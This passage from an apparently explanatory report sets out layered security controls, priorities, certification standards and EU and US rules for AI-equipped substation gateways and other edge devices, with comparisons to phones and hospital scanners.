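Cryptographers often avoid such estimates. According to *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), the usual proofs for layered encryption show that a key stays safe as long as one layer holds, whatever happens to the others. The proofs don't estimate how likely that is. The electricity company can't prove as much about its gateways, but it can assume that one component has failed completely and list what is left:

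- **A gateway's operating system.** The attacker controls the camera evidence, the gateway's part of the mediator and the local logs. The controller's limits, the operator and the light beam remain.
- **The update signing key.** The attacker can do the same to all 2,000 gateways. The same protections remain, but operators may receive hundreds of false requests at once, so the fleet limit becomes essential.
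- **The control room.** The attacker can open breakers directly, so rules for the gateways hardly matter. The control room needs its own protection.

If no control is left in one of these cases, the company should fix that gap before it adds another layer elsewhere. The exercise is also easier to check than a probability that nobody can measure.

### The framework on one page

The codes in the "Standard" column refer to controls in SP 800-53. The company should put a person's name next to each role.

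| Control | Kind | Owner | Standard | Evidence | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with risk tiers | Conventional | Head of substation security | ITSP.80.101 | Quarterly scan finds no unlisted device | Isolate the device until someone classifies it |
| Unique passwords, second factor | Conventional | Network manager | IA-2, IA-5 | Testers try default passwords at every site | Replace credentials, search the logs |
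| Segmentation | Conventional | Network manager | SC-7 | Monthly attempt to reach one gateway from another | Block the connection |
| Secure boot | Conventional | Gateway maker's head of product security | SI-7(9) | Production gateway refuses altered software | Restrict affected gateways to alerts |
| Attestation | Conventional | Security operations manager | RFC 9334 | Deliberately altered gateway fails | Remove breaker permission |
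| Encrypted storage, case switch | Conventional | Gateway maker's head of product security | SC-28, SR-9 | Ten-day attempt to extract the weights | Revoke credentials, replace the model |
| Signed updates, released in stages | Conventional | Update manager | SI-7 | Gateway rejects old and unsigned files | Stop the release, restore the previous version |
| Provenance of models | Both | Head of model development | SR-4, EN 304 223 | Two separate builds give the same hash | Hold the release |
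| Tests of the final model file | AI-specific | Test manager outside the model team | EN 304 223 | New errors below 12.5% for every message type | Reject the model |
| Training against printed patterns | AI-specific | Head of model development | ISO/IEC 27090 | Staff in patterned clothing walk past cameras | Warn crews, retrain |
| Mediator | Conventional | Control-room manager | AC-6, SI-10 | A test with 40 false requests opens no breaker | Disconnect the gateway from the breaker controls |
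| Light beam, manual switch | Conventional | Substation safety engineer | SI-17 | Trip test twice a year | Close the bay to crews |
| Monitoring | Both | Security operations manager | SI-4 | Time taken to find a secretly altered model | Check gateways by hand, send guards where needed |
| Incident response, disposal | Conventional | Security operations manager | IR-4, MP-6 | Yearly drill, no readable data on retired devices | Correct the procedure and repeat the test |

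The standards in the table mostly show where to file the evidence. The company still has to decide how strong each control must be, as it did when it set ten days for the extraction test. NIST's January outline lists SI-10, SI-17 and SR-4 as candidates for its predictive AI overlay, so evidence filed under them should remain useful. The outline also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so a new detection threshold should go through the same tests as a new model.

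The test manager works separately from the model team, as the light beam does from the camera, so that a failure in one is less likely to affect the other. A developer who overlooked a type of message in training may overlook it in testing too.

### What to do first

If the company can't afford all this in the first year, it should work in this order:

1. **Turn off breaker requests.** This costs almost nothing and removes the malicious update's 600,000 customer-hours from the list of likely losses. The company can restore the function once the mediator and the controller's limits work.
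2. **Close the easy routes into the network.** The worst outcome on the company's list begins with an attacker who uses gateways to enter 30 substations. After the Polish attacks, CISA told operators to change default passwords immediately, as Manufacturing Business Technology reported in *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. Segmentation comes next.
3. **Protect crews without the camera.** Light beams or gate switches should go first to the bays where people work most often.
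4. **Secure the updates.** The company should sign every file, test the final models, release them in stages and practise going back to an earlier version.
5. **Monitor a few clear signals**, such as wrong file hashes, failed logins and unexpected connections.
6. **Add attestation and training against printed patterns.**
7. **Leave until last** the leakage tests, multiple model versions and TEE inference.

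If crews already rely on the cameras for their safety, the third step should come first. Hardware is another exception, because the company can't easily add a TPM, encrypted memory or space for a second copy of the software later. It should include them in its next order of gateways, even if it won't use attestation until the following year.

For a grid operator that uses AI to predict equipment failures and balance loads, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests prioritising anomaly monitoring, the supply chain of AI sensors, and fail-safes against cascading outages. The company's plan includes all three, but puts passwords and segmentation ahead of them because the attackers in Poland didn't need to deceive an AI system.

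### A phone and a hospital scanner

The order changes with who holds the device and what a mistake would do.

| Rank | Substation gateway | Consumer phone | Hospital imaging device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No automatic breaker requests | Automatic signed updates | A clinician who can read the scan without the AI |
| 2 | Passwords and segmentation | Separation of apps, few permissions for the AI assistant | Segmentation and controlled access to scans |
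| 3 | Protection of crews without the camera | User's approval for payments and messages | Tests on the hospital's own scans, monitoring for drift |
| 4 | Signed and tested updates | Encrypted storage, remote erasure | Checks that nobody has altered a scan before the AI reads it |
| 5 | Basic monitoring | TEE for valuable models | Signed and tested updates |

A phone's owner has no security team, so the maker has to provide most of the protection and turn it on by default. The phone also runs apps from strangers and receives messages that could contain prompt injection. Limits on what its assistant may do are therefore more urgent than network segmentation, which the owner can't set up on a public mobile network. Protecting the model ranks last because stealing it mainly harms the developer, while stealing photographs or money harms the owner. A developer whose business depends on a secret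 model would rank it higher.

For a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose X-rays, the Canadian Centre emphasises control over where data go, monitoring of the model and protection against manipulated images. The scanner is less likely to be stolen than a gateway, because staff are usually nearby. However, the hospital should be more careful with automatic responses, because an attacker could deliberately trigger a tamper alarm to shut down a device that a patient needs. If an imaging device fails attestation, the hospital should turn off the AI and keep the scanner running, provided the two are separate enough.

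### The objection to more layers

Each layer costs money and may cause delays, block legitimate actions or introduce new flaws. These drawbacks are good reasons to leave some layers out, but their severity depends heavily on the device.

**Delay.** Suppose randomised layers slow the gateway's vision model from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds per image, and hashing its weights takes another 10. Running the model twice and hashing its weights twice for each image then takes 2 × (62 + 10) = 144 milliseconds, which is acceptable if the gateway checks one image a second. A car that processes 30 images a second has 33 milliseconds for each, so even one pass through the randomised model would be too slow.

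**Energy.** If the accelerator draws 2 watts while working, checking one image a second uses about 0.9 watt-hours a day at 19.5 milliseconds per image and about 3 watt-hours at 62 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for a gateway on mains power, but a 20-watt-hour battery that powered nothing else would last 21 days at the shorter time and less than seven at the longer one. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) therefore suggests light protection on small sensors and heavier protection on more capable gateways.

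The full version of ReQOR needs 2.1 gigabytes of extra memory, which may rule it out on a small gateway. Masking, which splits sensitive numbers into random parts so that an attacker learns less from the chip's emissions, requires a different chip. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking multiplied the product of chip area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4. That increase could be worthwhile to protect a very valuable model, but not a $150,000 model that the company can replace.

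If three layers each wrongly reject 2 per cent of genuine breaker requests, independently of one another, together they reject 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). The company should measure this rate as well as the share of attacks stopped, because someone can die when a genuine request is rejected.

A security product can introduce new flaws. In Poland, attackers got in through firewalls. SecurityWeek notes that these firewalls also handled remote connections, so an attacker who took one over defeated two layers of defence at once. Before adding a product, the company should ask what someone could do after taking it over. If a malware scanner had administrator rights on all 2,000 gateways, anyone who controlled its update server could control the fleet. For gateways that run only a few approved programs, blocking all other programs and checking file hashes is safer than installing a scanner.

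## Showing that the requirements are met: certification and law

The electricity company's own tests may satisfy its engineers, but a regulator or insurer will usually want independent evidence. Certificates provide some of it, although they differ greatly in what they cover. The law increasingly requires such evidence.

### Four kinds of assurance

Suppose the gateway maker promises that a thief can't extract the model's weights. It can support this promise in four ways.

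| Kind | Who vouches for it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | The maker | The maker takes responsibility for the claim | Whether anyone has tried to extract the weights |
| Independent test | A laboratory | Its staff tried for ten days on one production gateway and failed | Other attacks and later versions |
| Product certificate | A certification body | A particular version of the gateway met a named standard | Anything the standard omits |
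| Management-system certificate | A certification body | The maker follows set procedures for managing security | Whether this gateway is secure |

Buyers often mistake a manufacturer's declaration for a certificate. For example, the CE mark on most electronic products sold in the European Union is based on the manufacturer's own declaration. A declaration still has some value, because a false one can have legal consequences.

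A good test report can be more useful than a certificate because it describes what the testers tried and what they found. The buyer should ask for the full report instead of a summary. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system. A laboratory skilled at opening chips may never have looked for a backdoor in a model, so the company may need two laboratories.

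### Device and chip standards

EN 304 223 and the other AI standards contain little about hardware, so the company also has to apply standards for the device and its chips. None of these hardware standards, described below, includes a test of whether a model gives the right answers.

| Standard | Scope | Levels | Who tests | Treatment of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer devices connected to the internet | None | The maker or a laboratory | Protected only as software or data |
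| IEC 62443-4-1 | The development process for industrial products | Four, for the maturity of the process | Certification bodies | None specific to AI |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Industrial components | Four, for the strength of the attacker | Certification bodies and their laboratories | Protected only as software or data |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic modules | Four | Accredited laboratories | Covers only the encryption of the weights |
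| PSA Certified | Mainly chips and their basic software | Three main levels | Approved laboratories | Covers only the chip's protection of keys and software |
| SESIP | Chips and platforms for connected devices | Five | Mostly approved laboratories | As for PSA Certified |

**EN 303 645** is a minimum standard for consumer devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, it aims to stop elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. It bans default passwords shared by many devices and recommends secure boot. A companion specification, TS 103 701, describes how to test a product against it. Most thieves with laboratory equipment would still find a compliant product easy to break into, and the standard isn't designed for industrial equipment such as a substation gateway.

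**IEC 62443** suits the gateways better. Part 4-1 covers how the maker designs, tests and patches its products, and part 4-2 covers the product itself. Level 1 of part 4-2 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against similar attackers with far greater resources. At level 1, an embedded device must check the integrity of its boot software. At level 2, it must also check that this software is authentic, protect its debug ports and resist or detect tampering. The company should therefore ask for at least level 2, and for level 3 if it expects attackers like those in Poland.

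**FIPS 140-3** covers the cryptographic module, which is the part of a product that performs encryption and handles keys, such as a TPM or a software library. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate a module after a laboratory has tested it. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, level 3 requires the module to erase its secrets when someone opens its cover, and level 4 adds protection against fault injection. US agencies generally have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information.

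A supplier that calls its product "FIPS compliant" may mean only that it believes the product would pass, so the buyer should look up the certificate number. The buyer should also check which edition of the standard the certificate covers, because NIST scheduled certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list in September 2026.

**PSA Certified and SESIP** cover chips. At PSA Certified's first level, a laboratory reviews the chip maker's answers to a questionnaire. At the second level, the laboratory attacks the chip, mainly through software, and at the third it adds physical attacks. SESIP's levels range from a self-assessment to evaluations close to those for bank cards. Device makers can reuse a chip's results instead of paying for the same tests again, but only if they follow the chip maker's instructions, for example by turning on the bootloader's signature checks.

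For the gateways, a sensible combination is IEC 62443-4-2 for the device, FIPS 140-3 for the TPM, PSA Certified level 3 for the main processor if a processor certified to that level is available, and EN 304 223 for the models. However, nobody certifies the combination. Each part could pass even if the inference program fails to measure the weights before loading them. The company has to test how the parts work together itself, for example by altering one weight on a production gateway and checking that attestation fails.

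AI and hardware standards may become less separate. In May 2026 ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*. The company should compare this document with its device requirements before the next order.

### Assessing a system against EN 304 223

ETSI TS 104 216 is the method for checking whether an AI system meets EN 304 223. In January 2026, Wired-Gov, a site that carries British government announcements, described it as still in development. No established scheme appears to certify products against EN 304 223 yet. A buyer who receives such a certificate should ask who issued it, which test method they used and whether an accreditation body supervises them.

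TS 103 701, the method for consumer devices, shows how this kind of assessment can work. The maker states which provisions apply and describes how the product meets each one. The tester then checks whether the described design would satisfy the provision and whether the product matches the description. For the provision on hashes, a tester could read the developer's release procedure, download a model and compare its hash with the published one.

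Other provisions are much harder to assess. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but sets no pass mark. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether to accept a vision model that misses 5 per cent of people in patterned clothing. Until an assessment scheme settles such questions, the buyer should specify in the contract the attack to be tested, the number of attempts and the acceptable failure rate.

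### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of software components, and supply security updates, normally for free. Until then, EU radio equipment rules impose some security requirements on gateways with mobile modems.

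Article 13 of the Act sets a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The period has to reflect how long the product is expected to be in use, so a maker that sells gateways for ten years of service would struggle to justify only five years of patches. The maker will also need its chip supplier to commit to a similar period.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

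1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. A notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within one month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

Suppose the gateway maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that someone is exploiting a flaw. It has to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch becomes available on 21 December, the final report is due by 4 January. The maker needs staff who can meet these deadlines over a holiday. The electricity company may have separate reporting duties as an operator of critical infrastructure.

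The maker's obligations are less clear if an intruder fools the vision model with a patterned shirt. This might count as a vulnerability under the Act's broad definition, but it is also a known limitation of nearly every vision model. The maker should decide in advance which model failures it will report, and should record its reasons.

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Makers of certain "important" products, including home security cameras, can do so only if they fully apply suitable European standards or use an accepted certificate. Otherwise an outside body must take part in the assessment. Substation gateways probably belong to the ordinary class, because the Act lists security cameras among smart home products.

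### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. It sets no numerical thresholds, but where appropriate the developer has to address poisoned data and models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the requirement fits with this year's changes.

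These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, because standards and national authorities weren't ready, as the European Union explains in its preamble. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

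The amendment defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A gateway that can request that a breaker be opened to save someone's life almost certainly qualifies. A gateway that only reports intruders is less certain to qualify, and its provider should document why it does or doesn't count as high-risk. For this use, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself.

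A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. If the maker sells the first gateway of a type in November 2027, it can sell identical ones in 2028 under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares makers from recertifying old designs but also gives them a reason not to improve them. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a vision model is a significant change, so the maker should get legal advice before a major release.

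If the electricity company buys a gateway for sending alerts and adds the breaker function itself, it may become the provider of a high-risk system and unintentionally take on the maker's duties. The original maker must then supply documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The company should check for such a clause before it buys.

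### Harmonised standards and overlapping laws

A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally linked to a law. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. EN 304 223 is a European Standard but isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so conforming to it is useful evidence but doesn't create that presumption. The draft prEN 18282 is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of that Act. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act form a separate set.

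One product can fall under several laws:

| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Substation gateway with breaker requests | Yes, probably in the ordinary class | Probably high-risk from December 2027 |
| Home security camera | Yes, as an important product | Usually not high-risk, unless it identifies people remotely |
| Hospital imaging device | No, because medical device law applies instead | High-risk from August 2028 if the AI is a safety component or itself a medical device, and an outside body must assess it |
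| Factory robot | Yes | Mostly indirect, through new AI requirements in machinery law by August 2028 |

The maker of a gateway covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can do the security work once. The amended AI Act treats a product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The maker must therefore still address poisoned models and adversarial examples, and it must also show accuracy and robustness separately.

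### US procurement

The United States has no comparable law for edge AI products in general, but federal agencies can set conditions on what they buy. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set such conditions for AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the text of the main provision in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks from insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The definition of covered technology includes model weights. The strictest requirements should offer protection similar to what national security systems have. The Pentagon then has to change its procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors must follow the framework. It also has to weigh the framework's benefits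 against how much it would slow AI development.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, but it requires an update to Congress by 16 June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces a related provision that required a Pentagon-wide AI security policy by the same date, covering threats such as prompt injection and model extraction. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the section 1513 framework or a contract rule based on it. Contractors should prepare for both, but section 1513 alone doesn't yet specify which controls to install.

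The Pentagon's existing certification programme for contractors, CMMC, is also in doubt. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the AI framework is supposed to become part of it. But the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start on 10 November. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the first phase's self-assessments continue. In September the Pentagon was still studying contractors' suggestions, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

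Civilian agencies have moved faster on language models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes a clause from the General Services Administration, which runs many federal purchasing contracts. The clause took effect on 19 October and applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the relevant duties on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the AI. The clause would not cover a gateway with only a vision model, but it would probably cover one whose language model reads an agency's work orders.

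### What a certificate can miss

If a certificate lasts three years and the company releases a new vision model every quarter, the fleet runs 12 models in that time, and the laboratory may have tested only the first. ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, but it doesn't require an outside tester. Quantising a certified model again can also change its behaviour.

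After the test, someone may raise the detection threshold, turn on remote maintenance or edit the language model's instructions. EN 304 223 requires security risks to be reassessed when settings change, so the certificate should identify the tested settings as precisely as it identifies the firmware.

**Attacks outside the tested set.** Suppose testers try 300 printed patterns and none hides a person. If 1 per cent of such patterns worked, the chance that all 300 would fail would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 patterns of that kind would work. The calculation assumes that future patterns will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will try to make patterns that differ. It also doesn't apply to other kinds of disguise.

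Even expensive evaluations miss flaws. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in Infineon security chips that let an attacker with physical access extract secret keys. About 80 high-level certification evaluations over 14 years had missed it. The certificates still showed that the chips resisted many other attacks, but buyers who treated them as proof of security were wrong.

### Evidence to keep current

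ETSI (2026) argued in January that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Its specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. A small company can apply the same idea by keeping a dated file of evidence that states what would make each result expire.

| Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|
| Certificates, with the exact hardware and firmware versions | At expiry or when either version changes |
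| Model test results, filed under the model's hash | For every new model file or accelerator driver |
| Signed copy of the tested settings | When anyone changes a threshold, rule or instruction |
| Report on attempts to extract the weights | Yearly, and after a published attack on a similar chip |
| Software components and their known vulnerabilities | Daily, by automatic comparison |
| Attestation results for the fleet | Daily |

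The last row lets the company calculate how much of the fleet its evidence covers. If 1,900 of 2,000 gateways attest to the tested firmware, model and settings, the evidence covers 95 per cent of the fleet. The other 100 may be safe, but the company can't use the certificate to show it. This percentage is more useful to a regulator than the certificate alone.

If a full laboratory test cost $60,000, testing four releases a year would cost $240,000. The company could instead pay for one full test a year and run its own automated tests on the other three releases, with the laboratory choosing some of the test images in secret. A change of model architecture or a new dangerous function should trigger a full test immediately.

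### Should certification be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory certification is that buyers can't see most security weaknesses. If two gateways look alike and one costs $20 less because its maker skipped secure boot, careful makers lose sales. Some of the risk also falls on people outside the transaction, such as the 1,500 customers who lose power when a breaker opens. A voluntary certificate doesn't help them if the electricity company buys the cheaper, uncertified device.

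The most practical objection to certification is its cost. A $150,000 certificate adds $75 to the cost of each device for a manufacturer making 2,000 gateways, but only $1.50 for one making 100,000 cameras, so certification favours large manufacturers. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reports that CMMC's second phase was suspended because of concern about the burden on small defence contractors. Compulsory certification can also delay urgent patches if every change needs approval.

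Testers also lack agreed pass marks for AI. The EU had to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late. A compulsory certificate based on weak tests could make buyers less careful without making models much safer.

For most products, the Cyber Resilience Act makes security requirements compulsory without requiring outside certification. This is reasonable for ordinary edge devices. Where an edge device's failure could kill someone, outside assessment of boot security, updates, access control and independent safety devices is worth the cost, because testers know how to check them. For the models in these edge devices, the law should for now require published results from independent tests of the exact version in use. Pass-or-fail certificates for models should wait until different laboratories can reach the same verdict on the same model.
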